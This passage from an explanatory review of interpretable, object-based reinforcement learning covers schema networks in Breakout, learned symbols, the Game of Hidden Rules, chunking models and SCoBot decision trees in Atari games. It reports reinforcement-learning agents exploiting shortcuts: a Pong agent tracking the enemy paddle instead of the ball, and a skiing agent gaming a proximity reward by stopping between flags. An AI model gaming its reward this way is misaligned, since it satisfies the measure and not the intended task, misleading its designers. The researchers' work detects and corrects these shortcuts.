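| Frame 1 | (3, 6) | (5, 8) | (6, 8) |
| Frame 2 | (4, 7) | (5, 8) | (6, 8) |

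For b1, the schema requires the ball to be at (3, 6) in frame 1 and at (4, 7) in frame 2. The ball was at both positions, so the schema predicts a reward in frame 3. For b2, the ball would have to be at (4, 6) in frame 1 and at (5, 7) in frame 2. It was at neither position in those frames, so the schema predicts nothing. In Gorodetskiy and colleagues' version, a "destroying" schema with the same preconditions would remove b1 from the screen, and a ball rising from the right would need a separate schema.

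The schema's preconditions include only what is near the brick, so raising the paddle by a few pixels or rearranging the bricks does not change how the schema applies.

### Finding the schemas

To learn schemas, the system turns its experience into a table X. Each row lists the attributes of one entity and its neighbours at one moment, as ones and zeros. A column y records whether the attribute to be predicted was on at the next moment. A schema is a binary column w with a 1 for each attribute it requires. The product (1 − x)·w counts the unmet preconditions for a row x. The schema fires for b1, where the count is 0, but not for b2, where it is 2.

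With the schemas as columns of a matrix W, and f_W(X) for their joint predictions, the aim is to minimise

(1/D) |y − f_W(X)|₁ + C |W|₁.

The first term is the share of the D rows that the schemas predict incorrectly. The second is the total number of preconditions multiplied by a constant C, which sets the penalty for complexity. Suppose a reward follows 20 rows out of 1,000, and C is 0.001. With no schemas, the total is 0.02. One schema with three preconditions that predicts all 20 rewards lowers the total to 0.003. Six schemas that each add a brick colour as a fourth precondition predict the rewards equally well, but their total is 0.024, which is worse than having no schemas.

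An exact solution is out of reach except in very small environments, because the number of possible sets of schemas is enormous. Kansky and colleagues therefore add one schema at a time:

1. Pick a case in which the attribute came on but no existing schema predicted it.
2. Find a schema that covers this case, never gives a false alarm anywhere in the data, and covers as many other missed cases as possible.
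3. Remove as many preconditions as possible without causing a false alarm.
4. Add the schema and repeat, up to a fixed limit.

Steps 2 and 3 are linear programs, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. To make them linear, the method temporarily lets a precondition count as a fraction between 0 and 1. The answers are usually whole numbers. When they are not, an exact search over the few remaining candidates finds a whole-number answer.

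Step 3 resembles explanation-based learning, which dropped the colours of the box and the table because the proof did not use them. Step 3 has weaker support for dropping a colour, because it relies only on the absence of any case in the data where the colour matters. If every brick in training gives a point, there is no basis for keeping colour, and the method will be wrong about the first brick that takes a point away. The method can also keep conditions that don't matter. Gorodetskiy and colleagues found that some of their schemas made an outcome depend on the player's action when it did not in the game, because the two had coincided during training. Kansky and colleagues call schemas causal, but the learning procedure only checks that a schema never fails on the recorded cases.

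### Planning backwards from a reward

The system uses the schemas to plan instead of learning a policy. A forward pass first works out which attributes and rewards might be reachable within a fixed number of steps. This pass overestimates what is reachable. If an object could move to A or to B, the pass counts both positions as reachable, along with any reward that would require the object to be in both places at once.

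The planner then takes the soonest reward on the list, assumes that it happens, and searches backwards for a way to bring it about. A reward in frame 12 might require the ball to be just below a brick in frame 11. That requires the ball to have left the paddle in frame 6, which requires two moves to the left before then. When several schemas could produce the same result, each is a separate route to try. If every route fails, the planner moves on to the next reward. Once it has found a plan, it avoids as many losses as it can, carries out the actions, and plans again.

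The planner can use only rewards that fall within its planning window. In Gorodetskiy and colleagues' Breakout runs, the agent sometimes cleared a path to the top wall and then left bricks standing because the planner could no longer find a reward within that window.

### The Breakout results

Kansky and colleagues compared Schema Networks with A3C, a model-free method in which many copies of an agent play at once and train one shared network. They tested both on versions of Breakout with new layouts, without further training. One version of A3C received only the image, while another also received 34 channels of information about which pixels belonged to which shapes and parts of the paddle. The table gives average scores per episode with standard deviations.

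| Test | Schema Networks | A3C with entities | A3C, image only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 41.42 ± 6.29 | 11.10 ± 17.44 | 0.60 ± 20.05 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 35.22 ± 12.23 | 8.00 ± 14.61 | 9.55 ± 17.44 |
| Group of bricks that reappears at random | 21.38 ± 5.02 | 6.88 ± 6.19 | 6.83 ± 5.02 |
| Three balls to juggle, no bricks | −0.11 ± 0.34 | −17.52 ± 17.39 | −39.35 ± 14.57 |

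Juggling has no bricks, so an agent can only lose points, and Schema Networks lost almost none. Another comparison used Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed for transfer, which freezes the old network and trains a new copy that can use the old one's features. After training on 100,000 frames of ordinary Breakout, Progressive Networks still needed much of another 45,000 frames to learn the version with the wall. The Schema Network already had every schema it needed, so it learned nothing from those extra frames.

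Another experiment tested whether the agents had learned what causes a reward. In training, bricks of six colours gave a point and bricks of two colours took one away, mixed at random. In the test, the good bricks filled one half of the wall and the bad ones the other, so an agent that had learned which colours gave points should aim at the good half. Schema Networks averaged 5.77 ± 4.30, A3C with entities 1.55 ± 6.41, and A3C with the image alone −3.80 ± 7.55. Kansky and colleagues report that A3C showed no preference for either half.

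### How fair was the comparison?

For the layout tests, A3C trained on 200,000 frames of standard Breakout, while Schema Networks trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version, Mini Breakout. Kansky and colleagues averaged A3C's scores over the best two of its five runs, but averaged their own system's scores over all five. These differences make the results harder to interpret, although they should have helped A3C, which had more training on a game closer to the tests and had its three worst runs excluded.

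A more serious problem is that Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on the standard game that it trained on. Its score of 11.10 with the raised paddle could mean that it played the standard game well but transferred badly, or that it never learned to play well. 200,000 frames is less than an hour of play at an Atari console's 60 frames per second, and A3C's training on Mini Breakout did not converge reliably. The colour test avoids this problem because both systems trained to convergence on the same 200,000 frames. It is the best-controlled comparison in the paper and has the smallest gap, about four points, which is less than either system's standard deviation.

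A3C also received information about objects, so Schema Networks did not outperform it merely because they were given positions that A3C would have had to find in the pixels. Both systems received this information without errors. A vision system that sometimes lost the ball would have been a problem for Schema Networks in particular, because their learning method cannot tolerate contradictions. If the same situation leads to two different outcomes, a schema that predicts one will wrongly predict it when the other occurs. Kansky and colleagues removed such contradictions from the data before learning, and they list determinism, binary variables and certainty about the entities among the simplifications they wanted to drop.

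Most importantly, every layout test kept the physics of Breakout and changed what the player had to do. This favours a world model with a planner over a policy trained on a single layout, as moving the door did in the grid room. The results are therefore good evidence for learning a world model, but they do not isolate the benefit of writing it as rules. Isolating that benefit would require a comparison with a planner that uses a neural network to predict how objects interact. Kansky and colleagues mention two such networks, Interaction Networks and the Neural Physics Engine, but nobody had yet applied either to reinforcement learning.

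The results also leave unclear how much objects alone contribute. The extra channels raised A3C's average scores with the higher paddle, in juggling and in the colour test, but made little difference with the middle wall or the reappearing bricks. By contrast, Mathew and colleagues found more orderly transfer in the Game of Hidden Rules with an object encoding and no explicit rules. Other researchers have since tried object-based agents on a wider range of Atari games.

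Gorodetskiy and colleagues provide some independent support for the schemas. Their version learned Breakout in far fewer steps than DQN, though they show only one DQN run. Without retraining, their version also scored about as well with two balls as with one.

### What a schema explains

Kansky and colleagues argue that people can interpret schemas because each one isolates a separate cause, which makes it easier to trace a wrong prediction to the part of the model responsible. This is plausible for a single schema but less clear for the complete model. Gorodetskiy and colleagues allowed up to 500 schemas for each attribute, and the planner copies them across every position and time step. Neither group tested whether people could follow the complete model.

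The plan is faithful in the sense used earlier, since the agent moves left because a particular chain of schemas leads from that move to a reward. Somebody could also intervene by deleting the schema for a brick hit from the left and checking whether the agent stops aiming for such hits, though neither paper reports such an experiment. As in MYCIN, the rules don't include the reasons they hold. Nothing in the model explains why a ball rebounds, so the program has no basis for predicting what a heavier ball would do.

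When the game changes, Gorodetskiy and colleagues' version deletes any schema that makes a false prediction and learns a replacement. It can discard one schema and keep the others, which is harder to do with the weights of a policy network. The replacement can still only use attributes on the list.

### Can a program learn its own symbols?

A sceptic could object that the researchers had already done the hard part by supplying the classes and relations in Taxi and labelling every pixel in Breakout. Finding the rules is comparatively easy once somebody has divided the world into balls, bricks and paddles.

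James, Rosman and Konidaris (2020) partly answered this objection in *Learning Portable Representations for High-Level Planning* with an agent that learns its own symbols. The agent starts with a set of skills, such as "go to the end of the corridor", and tries them many times. It groups the attempts by where they ended. For each group, it learns which states the skill can start from and which states it leads to, and these sets of states become its symbols. These symbols are enough for planning, because a plan works if each skill ends in a state where the next can start.

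Symbols based on map coordinates would be useless in a different building. James and colleagues therefore had the agent learn symbols from its own viewpoint, using what was nearby. In a simple building with corridors, it found three symbols, which the researchers named "wall-junction", "window-junction" and "dead-end". One of the agent's rules is that going outward from either junction leads to a dead end.

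This viewpoint loses information, however. Going inward from a dead end seemed to lead to a window-junction half the time and a wall-junction the other half, but only because the building's dead ends look alike. To tell them apart, the agent numbers the places in the building and counts which number leads to which. It has to relearn the numbering in each new building but can reuse the symbols and rules. James and colleagues proved that the symbols and rules, combined with the numbering, are enough to calculate whether a plan will succeed.

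After earlier tasks, the agent needed fewer samples before its model gave known optimal two-step plans an average probability above 0.75. When steering a rod past blocks, it went from needing about 600 samples to 330 after two earlier tasks, a transfer ratio of 0.55. In the Treasure Game, a maze with ladders, keys and levers, the number fell from 1,600 to about 700 after seven levels, a ratio of 0.44. The baseline used the same method with symbols tied to each task, so the comparison isolates the value of portable symbols but does not show how they compare with learned features in a neural network.

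In the Treasure Game, the agent was given a list of the types of object around it, so someone had to define those types in advance. In *Autonomous Learning of Object-Centric Abstractions for High-Level Planning*, James, Rosman and Konidaris (2022) had the agent work out the types itself by grouping objects that its skills affect in the same way. With three blocks to stack, the agent found that they all behaved alike and reduced 30 separate rules to 6 general ones. In Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things, it learned from images of the objects and needed fewer samples with each new task.

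The types the agent finds are not always the ones people would choose. In a crafting game with 23 objects, it found six types rather than categories such as "grass" or "iron". They included things that it could pick up and use for crafting, and things that it could pick up but not use. The second group existed only because the agent had never happened to use those objects in its 20 practice episodes. The logic of its rules is explicit, but a person has to look at the states behind names such as "type2" and "symbol_41" to find out what they mean, much as they would to interpret a learned feature.

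The researchers still supplied three things. They separated the objects, so the Minecraft agent received a picture of each one and never had to find it in a scene. They provided the skills, one of which, ToggleDoor, already singles out doors as things worth acting on. They also told the agent its location, and it had to relearn the symbols tied to particular places in every new task. The objection is therefore weaker, but it still stands. A program can learn which objects behave alike if someone has told it where the objects are and given it useful skills for acting on them.

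Even a well-learned object type fails when a familiar object starts to behave differently. *RoleWorld* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in survival games where cows might attack or stone might yield diamonds. A language model wrote the rules, which refer to roles such as "source of a material", and the agent revises its beliefs about which object fills which role as it plays. In worlds that changed what each task depends on, the agent earned an average reward of 6.8, compared with 1.4 when the researchers froze the roles. It can only choose among roles it already has, so it still cannot handle an object that does something entirely new.

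## The same network with two encodings in the Game of Hidden Rules

The Breakout results left open how much a list of objects helps a learner that has no explicit rules. Mathew and colleagues tested this more directly by training two neural networks of the same type on the Game of Hidden Rules. One received the board as a set of maps, the other as a list of objects.

### The game

The board has six rows and six columns, with a bucket at each corner. Nine pieces stand on random squares, each in one of four colours and one of four shapes. The player chooses a piece and a bucket, and the game accepts or rejects the move according to a hidden rule. An accepted piece leaves the board, and the episode ends when the board is empty. The same rule then applies to a new random board.

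The main transfer experiments used 13 simple rules from four families:

- Colour and shape rules give each colour or shape its own bucket. Under one of them, red pieces go in bucket 0 and blue pieces in bucket 1.
- Quadrant rules give each quarter of the board its own bucket, such as the nearest one.
- Bucket-order rules accept any piece, but the player has to use the buckets in a certain order, such as clockwise.
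- Reading-order rules accept any bucket, but the pieces have to leave from left to right and top to bottom, or in reverse.

Compound rules combine two of these, for example by requiring reading order and the nearest bucket together.

An agent loses a point for each rejected move. The next bucket in a clockwise sequence depends on the previous one, so the agent also receives its last six successful moves and the boards on which it made them. Without this history, the agent with maps could not learn the clockwise rule at all.

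### One red square, encoded twice

Suppose a red square is in the top left corner of the board, in column 1 and row 6. The feature maps are eight grids of 36 numbers (288 in total), one grid for each colour and one for each shape. The piece appears as a 1 in the top left corner of both the "red" grid and the "square" grid. Only their shared location indicates that the two 1s belong to the same piece, and the network has to learn to connect them.

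The object encoding puts everything about the piece into one record of 20 digits. Mathew, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Metrology for Artificial Intelligence*, write it out as follows:

| Colour | Shape | Column | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0100 | 100000 | 000001 |

Nine such records describe the full board in 180 digits. If the piece were one square to the right, its column would be 010000 and the other digits would stay the same. In the maps, both marks would move to different inputs with their own weights.

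Each encoding of a board can be converted into the other, so both agents have the same information about the board. In this respect the comparison is fairer than those in Taxi, where one program was given a relation for touching a wall. The encodings still made some rules much easier to learn than others. The table gives the median number of moves each agent made, starting from scratch, before its first run of ten correct moves.

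| Rule | Feature maps | Object records |
|---|---|---|
| Each colour has its own bucket | 9,527 | 565 |
| Use the buckets clockwise | 32,638 | 738 |
| Remove pieces in reading order | 1,071 | 689 |
| Use the nearest bucket | 273 | 667 |
| Reading order and nearest bucket | 1,189 | 2,478 |

The colour rule is hard for the map agent because "red" is a different input on every square, whereas in the object records the digit for red is always in the same position. The nearest-bucket rule favours the map agent because each square has one correct bucket, whatever piece is on it, and the map agent has separate inputs for every square. The object agent has to combine a column and a row.

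The transfer ratios are based on when an agent first makes ten correct moves in a row, which can happen long before it plays reliably. Under another rule, where the player has to remove one piece of each shape in a repeating order, the map agent reached this point after a median of 2,377 moves. Its average error rate did not settle below 25% until after about 14,000 episodes, each at least nine moves long.

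### Transfer between simple rules

For each rule, Mathew and colleagues trained five networks from different random starting weights and saved them as checkpoints. They then started three training runs on a new rule from each checkpoint, which gave 15 runs for each pair of rules. The transfer ratios compare the median over these runs with the median over runs trained from scratch. Both sets of runs use the same algorithm, as the formal definition of negative transfer requires.

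With object records, transfer depended on whether the rules belonged to the same family. Training on one bucket-order rule consistently made other bucket-order rules easier to learn, and the same was true among colour and shape rules. Training on either quadrant rule helped moderately with learning the other. Transfer between families was often negative. Training on bucket-order rules regularly interfered with learning colour and shape rules, and vice versa.

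With feature maps, the results were erratic. Some related rules helped each other, including two shape rules with strong transfer in both directions, but so did some pairs with nothing obvious in common. Results were most unstable for the clockwise rule, where earlier training could speed up learning or severely slow it, depending on the checkpoint. In several cases, a network already trained on the clockwise rule took longer to learn it again than a network starting from scratch.

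The positive transfer with object records is unlikely to come from reusing a whole rule. After a piece goes into bucket 0, the clockwise rule requires bucket 1 next and the counterclockwise rule requires bucket 3, yet learning either rule made the other easier to learn. The object agent may have kept something more general, such as a tendency to check which bucket it used last and ignore colours and shapes. That would also explain the negative transfer, since an agent with this tendency would start learning a colour rule by ignoring colour, the only feature that matters. Mathew and colleagues did not examine the networks' internals to test this.

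They also analysed the pattern of transfer by grouping the rules in two ways. One grouping put together rules that were helped or hindered by the same earlier training, and the other put together rules that had similar effects on later learning. With object records, the two groupings largely agreed, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.63, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the level expected by chance. With feature maps, the index was 0.17.

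Part of that gap may be due to scale. The analysis used differences in move counts instead of ratios. Among the simple rules with published move counts, the map agent's counts ranged from 273 to 32,638, so a few rules with high counts could dominate its groupings. The object agent's counts for the same rules all lay between 565 and 829. The researchers also had to fill in untested pairs with averages.

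### Two compound rules with different results

One compound rule requires the player to remove pieces in reading order and put each in the nearest bucket. When the agents had first learned the two component rules separately, the object agent's transfer ratio fell to about 0.2, while the map agent's stayed close to 1.

The object agent had more to gain, because it needed about twice as many moves as the map agent to learn this rule from scratch. A ratio of 0.2 still reduces its moves from 2,478 to about 500, well below the map agent's 1,200 or so. The object agent even seems to need fewer than 2,478 moves when the earlier training is included. It takes 689 and 667 moves to learn the two components from scratch, which brings the total to about 1,850. This total is rough because the agent learned one component after the other and kept training beyond its first ten correct moves.

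It is less clear that the agent combined the two components. Some sequences of unrelated rules, including those with counterclockwise bucket order or a colour rule, also gave strong positive transfer to this compound rule, so some of the benefit may come from general practice with the records.

The other compound rule combines colours with bucket order: a red piece goes in bucket 0, then a blue one in bucket 1, a black one in bucket 2 and a yellow one in bucket 3, and the cycle repeats. Both agents benefited from learning the components first. The object agent's ratio was about 0.5, but the map agent's was about 0.13 after training on the colour rule alone. This is the opposite of the result for reading order, and it weakens Mathew and colleagues' general conclusion that object records are better for combining what an agent has learned. The map agent probably benefited more because the colour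 rule is very hard to learn from maps, so an agent that already knows it has done most of the learning.

The object agent also suffered more from unhelpful preparation:

| Earlier training | Feature maps | Object records |
|---|---|---|
| Colour rule only | about 0.13 | well below 1 |
| Bucket order only | a much smaller gain | above 1.7 |
| Unrelated rules only | mostly 1.2 to 1.8 | above 3 in several cases |

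Bucket order is half of the compound rule, but learning it alone made the object agent slower. When the agent learned reading order or the nearest-bucket rule first and bucket order second, its ratio rose above 2, and in some cases above 3. Learning a component of the new task therefore does not guarantee positive transfer. An agent that has learned to put any piece in the next bucket still has to learn that colour matters, and may first have to unlearn a policy that ignores colour.

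Mathew and colleagues found in their 2025 experiments that an agent lost much of the benefit of learning both components if it then trained on a third rule. Training a neural network on a new rule changes the same weights that encode the old ones, whereas a program that stores its rules separately could learn a third without changing the other two.

### Pieces on new squares

The 2025 report also contains the only test in which the board changed in the same way for both agents. During training, pieces stood only on the white squares of a checkerboard pattern. In the test, at least one piece stood on a square that the agent had never seen occupied. Mathew and colleagues measured what share of all errors occurred in the test. If an agent played equally often and equally well in both conditions, the share would be 50%.

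For most rules, the object agent's share was between 49% and 55%, so new squares made little difference. The map agent's share was generally between 50% and 75%, but it was 90% for a colour rule and a shape rule, and 99–100% for the two quadrant rules. The object agent also did worst on the quadrant rules, at 65%.

The choice of test squares favours object records. The white squares of a checkerboard include every row and every column, so the object agent had already seen each row and column digit, and only the combinations were new. In the maps, each unused square has its own inputs, which were 0 throughout training, so the network could not learn what a mark there meant. The result clearly shows how an encoding determines what counts as new, but it does not show that object records help with every kind of unfamiliar board.

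The agents took different tests in the 2026 report, so their results are not directly comparable. The map agent again faced new squares, and its error rate rose from about 25–35% to 55–75% for most rules. The object agent trained with 9 pieces and then played with 16. Its errors increased modestly for colour and shape rules but often much more for rules about order, which require it to keep track of more pieces.

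### What else differed between the agents

Both networks are transformers, which process a set of items by letting each one draw on information from the others. Besides the encoding, the networks differ in what counts as an item. For the map agent, an item is a whole board, and there are seven: the current board and six earlier ones. For the object agent, an item is a single piece on a single board, so there are up to 63, and the network can compare individual pieces directly.

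The agents also choose moves differently. The map agent has 144 possible actions, one for each combination of square and bucket, while the object agent has 36, one for each combination of piece and bucket. The researchers block moves from empty squares, so both agents have 36 choices on a full board. But each of the map agent's actions is tied to a particular square, so the agent can practise it only when a piece is there. Because the agents differ in their actions as well as their encodings, the encoding itself may not account for the whole difference in their results.

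The 15 runs for each pair are also less informative than 15 independent runs, because each group of three shares a checkpoint. Mathew and colleagues made hundreds of comparisons and describe all their work as exploratory. The broad contrast between regular and erratic transfer is better supported than any single ratio.

Neither agent produced a rule that a person could read. The object agent's input is readable, but its computation is as opaque as the other agent's. The researchers wrote the correct rule, so they can check whether an agent's moves follow it. They call the object agent's behaviour more interpretable and infer that it formed "strong relational abstractions", but their evidence is the pattern of transfer. They did not, for instance, find activations that represented the last bucket used and change them to see whether the next move changed.

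### Predicting transfer from a readable graph

Mathew and colleagues had to train the agents on a pair of rules to find out whether one would help or hinder the other. With a simpler learner, it is possible to predict this in advance. Wu (2025), in *From Dionysius Emerges Apollo*, a doctoral dissertation on how people and machines find patterns in sequences, describes a hierarchical chunking model that stores everything it learns in a readable graph. A chunk is a string of symbols that the model treats as a unit. In its basic form, the model learns as follows:

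1. It starts with single symbols as its only chunks.
2. It divides the sequence into chunks, always taking the longest one that fits.
3. It counts how often each chunk occurs and how often each one follows another.
4. It tests whether neighbouring chunks occur independently of each other.
5. Among the pairs that fail the test, it joins the most frequent one into a new chunk, and then divides the sequence again.

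The model stops when all its chunks appear independent. Suppose it has divided a sequence into 1,000 chunks, of which 200 are A and 200 are B. If A and B were independent, B would follow A about 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40 times. If B actually follows A 150 times, the test statistic, χ², is about 473, far above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The model can then add AB to its list, with links in the graph from A and B to AB.

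Suppose a model that has learned AB, CD and ABCD moves to a new source of sequences that often contains ABCDAB. Its graph already includes ABCD and AB, so it needs only one more chunk. If the new source instead consists of BC and DA, the larger chunks don't help and can do harm. Whenever A comes before BC, the model takes AB as the longest match and leaves C by itself, so it fails to count that instance of BC. Anyone who compares the model's graph with the structure of the new source can predict both outcomes before any training.

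Wu tested this with one trained graph and two new sources. Over the first 500 steps, the trained model did better than an untrained one when its chunks overlapped with those of the new source, and worse when they conflicted. In the conflicting case, it eventually learned the new structure, but more slowly than the untrained model. The version in this experiment gradually forgets chunks it no longer uses, which helps it recover.

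The prediction requires knowing both the model and the new source. Wu knew the source because she generated the sequences herself. With natural data, someone would first have to discover the structure of the new task, which is much of what the learner is meant to do. Mathew and colleagues also knew the structure of every new task because they wrote the rules, but they had no comparable description of what their agents had learned.

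The comparison with a neural network also favoured Wu's model, because she had generated the artificial test sequences by repeatedly joining pairs of chunks, which is the structure the model looks for. The model recovered the structure of these sequences from less data than a small recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time, and its lead grew as the structure became deeper. Wu's proof that the model finds the correct graph, given a long enough sequence, applies only to sequences built this way.

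The graph faithfully shows how the model divides a sequence, because the model uses those same chunks to divide it. When Wu ran the model on the text of *The Hunger Games*, it built up phrases such as "our district" and "in the school", and a reader can trace each back to its parts. The graph does not explain why the parts belong together. It also cannot express a rule such as "red pieces go in bucket 0", because the model only records which symbols tend to follow one another and does not choose actions.

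Its chunks are also specific to particular symbols, so the basic model would have to learn ABBA and CDDC separately, even though they have the same pattern. Wu addressed this by replacing the first two different symbols in each sequence with X and Y, so that both sequences become XYYX. The model could then recognise a familiar pattern in new symbols and predict the rest of the sequence from its first few elements. As with the object types in earlier systems, though, the researcher decided which differences the model should ignore.

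## Object-based agents in Atari and the Pong shortcut

Wu decided before training which differences her model should ignore. Researchers in Darmstadt trained an agent to play the Atari game Pong, then read its decision rules and found that it was using information it should have ignored.

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) designed Successive Concept Bottleneck Agents (SCoBots) so that every stage passes on only quantities that a person can name. Like the object-oriented programs for Taxi, a SCoBot works from a list of objects, but it learns a policy instead of a world model and does not plan.

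### From the screen to a decision tree

Building a SCoBot takes four steps:

1. An object extractor lists the objects on the screen, with properties such as class, current and previous position, size and colour.
2. A relation extractor applies functions that people wrote in advance, such as the vertical distance between two objects or the speed of one.
3. A small neural network learns to choose moves from these numbers. It trains with PPO, a widely used model-free method.
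4. An algorithm called VIPER then turns the network's policy into a decision tree, which plays in the network's place.

A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a move. In a skiing game, for example, one path leads to "right" because the horizontal distance between the skier and the left flag is more than 15 pixels. The path is a faithful explanation of the move because the tree chooses the move, but it may not be faithful to the original network, which the tree only imitates.

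The tree depends heavily on the relations. When Delfosse and colleagues left them out, the tree-based agents did worse on six of nine games, but the neural versions did noticeably worse on only one. A tree that tests one number at a time has no simple way to subtract one position from another, which a network can do inside its layers.

With the relations, SCoBots did about as well as or better than pixel-based agents on all nine games after the same 20 million frames of training. But the researchers read the objects from the game's memory, so SCoBots did not have to find them in the picture. The pixel-based agents were also weak on the version of the games used for this comparison, scoring 790 in Kangaroo, compared with 13,297 on an older version.

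### One decision in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the ball gets past the opponent. The final score is the difference in points and ranges from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues followed a decision through the tree and found that it depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

Suppose a tree moves the agent's paddle towards the height of the enemy's paddle, and another tree moves it towards the height of the ball. In this made-up example, heights are in pixels from the top of the screen:

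| | Agent's paddle | Enemy's paddle | Ball | Tree that follows the enemy | Tree that follows the ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Pong | 90 | 118 | 120 | down | down |
| Enemy stands still | 90 | 60 | 120 | up | down |

In ordinary Pong the two trees almost always agree, because the game moves the enemy's paddle towards the ball with a slight delay. Delfosse and colleagues let a random agent play for 100,000 frames and found a correlation of 0.996 between the vertical positions of the enemy's paddle and the ball. The ball also flickers, which may make the enemy's paddle the more reliable cue. An agent that follows the enemy's paddle still wins points, so the reward does little to steer it towards the ball.

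The tree's shortcut was to rely on the wrong object, the enemy. That object was labelled correctly, so this was not a reasoning shortcut, in which explicit rules receive concepts with the wrong meaning.

To test this interpretation of the tree, the researchers made the enemy invisible but let it keep playing. Both the SCoBots and the pixel-based agents fell to the level of random play.

Hiding the enemy also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could itself disrupt a pixel-based agent. A variation called Lazy Enemy avoids this by leaving the enemy visible but keeping it still while the ball travels towards the agent. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) creates this variation by changing the game's memory as it runs. Pixel-based PPO agents scored 16.0 on ordinary Pong and −12.6 against the lazy enemy.

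### Why the heat maps looked right

Researchers had already examined pixel-based Pong agents with importance maps, heat maps showing which parts of the image matter most to the network's choice. The maps highlighted both paddles and the ball. This looked reassuring, since a good player would watch the ball, line up their own paddle and aim away from the opponent.

A heat map shows which pixels are important but not how the network uses them. An agent that watches the enemy to aim past it could produce the same map as one that watches the enemy to find the ball. The tree distinguishes these two uses because the relation it tests is explicit. The maps were easy to follow, but they did not faithfully explain why the agent moved.

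However, the tree was not proof of anything about the pixel-based networks. The evidence against them came from the altered games, and anyone can run such tests on an agent without using symbols. The tree was useful for choosing which of the many possible alterations to try. Heat maps can also be combined with such tests. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, researchers measured agents' attention to objects during training and recoloured parts of Breakout to see how attention related to robustness.

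### Removing the enemy

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the problem by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and retraining the agent, so that no relation could refer to the enemy. The new agent could play both ordinary Pong and the version with the invisible enemy. On ordinary Pong it scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before the fix and 16.4 for the pixel-based agent. It no longer had the enemy's position, but it won points with steep shots that were hard for the enemy to reach.

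The object list therefore did not prevent the shortcut, and even supplied the misleading distance as a ready-made number. But it let a person see the fault in the tree and remove it by deleting one named object. Someone could also paint over the enemy's paddle in a pixel-based agent's input images and retrain the agent, but they would first have to suspect that it was relying on the paddle.

Deleting the right object requires knowing what matters in the game, and people can get this wrong. In Boxing, agents scored 97.1 with the full set of concepts but only 69.0 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant.

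The researchers also used the named relations to write extra rewards. In the skiing game, they first rewarded the agent for getting close to the flags, but it learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only after they added a reward for speed. With both rewards it scored −6,530, up from −23,004 without guidance. The human score was −4,336.

### When the agent has to find the objects

The SCoBot agent in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting, 2024) used a detector that learned to find objects in the picture without labels, so it did not have the advantage of reading them from memory. Its final policy was a set of if-then rules instead of a tree. The table gives the score of the best version of each agent.

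| Agent | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, objects from memory | 15.0 | 91.2 |
| Rules, objects from the detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Pixel-based network | 16.4 | 90.3 |

In Pong, the agent's score dropped only a little when it had to find the objects itself. In Boxing, its score fell by almost half because errors in the detector carried over into the relations and the rules. Even the Pong result depended on choosing a good configuration. With the full set of relations, the same kind of agent averaged only −7.6, or −3.2 with a smaller network.

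Extracting readable rules could itself lower performance, too. With perfect object positions and the full set of relations, one neural policy scored 17.4 in Pong, but the rules extracted from it scored only 4.8, so they describe how a much weaker player makes its decisions.

### Simpler games and human players

The Pong result raised the question of how many other agents depend on shortcuts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) uses an expanded version of HackAtari to test agents on 32 variations of 17 games. Most of the variations make a game easier or change details that should not matter, because an agent that fails on a harder game may just lack the skill. In one variation, the cars on a busy road stand still while a chicken crosses. In another, the monkeys and falling coconuts are removed from Kangaroo, so the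 player can walk safely to the goal.

They also ran an online study with human players on 15 of the games and one variation of each. The paper reports 128 participants in its description of the method and 134 in its results. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15 minutes while the researchers recorded the score, and then played the variation for 15 minutes.

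People did better on the variation than on the original in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse in Bank Heist, where the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player, and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, where it changed the maze. The agents' scores dropped on most variations. In Kangaroo without enemies, the average human score rose from 460 to 2,431, while the PPO agent's fell from 13,525 to zero.

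Blüml and colleagues measured the change relative to each player's own starting level, after subtracting the score of a random agent:

change = [(new score − random score on the new game) − (old score − random score on the old game)] / |old score − random score on the old game|

A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions of Pong, which gives the following results for Lazy Enemy:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy Enemy | Change |
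|---|---|---|---|
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |
| PPO, pixels | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA, pixels | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO, object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |

People improved by 55% but still lost badly, while IMPALA, another model-free method, beat the enemy despite getting slightly worse. The measure is useful for studying how well each player adapts, but not for comparing how well they play the new game.

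The study also favoured people in two ways. People could keep learning during their 15 minutes on the variation, whereas the agents could not, and some of people's improvement may have come from practice on the original game. The researchers chose the 15 variations because they expected people to cope with them and most agents did worse on them. The results therefore show that agents can fail on changes that people handle easily, but they overstate how often this happens across all possible changes.

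### What object inputs protected against

The object-based agents coped well with colour changes. When the researchers coloured the paddle and ball red in Breakout, the pixel-based PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4. The score of an agent that received only binary masks, which show where objects are but not their colours, fell from 259 to 256. Advocates of neurosymbolic systems would predict this result, although the agent had a neural policy and no explicit rules.

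Changes to the gameplay were much harder for the agents to handle. In Frostbite, where the player jumps between moving ice floes, the researchers lined the floes up and kept them still. The object-based agents had all scored at least 265 points on the original game, but they scored between 1 and 70 on this version. An accurate list of floes doesn't help much if the policy has only learned when to jump between moving ones.

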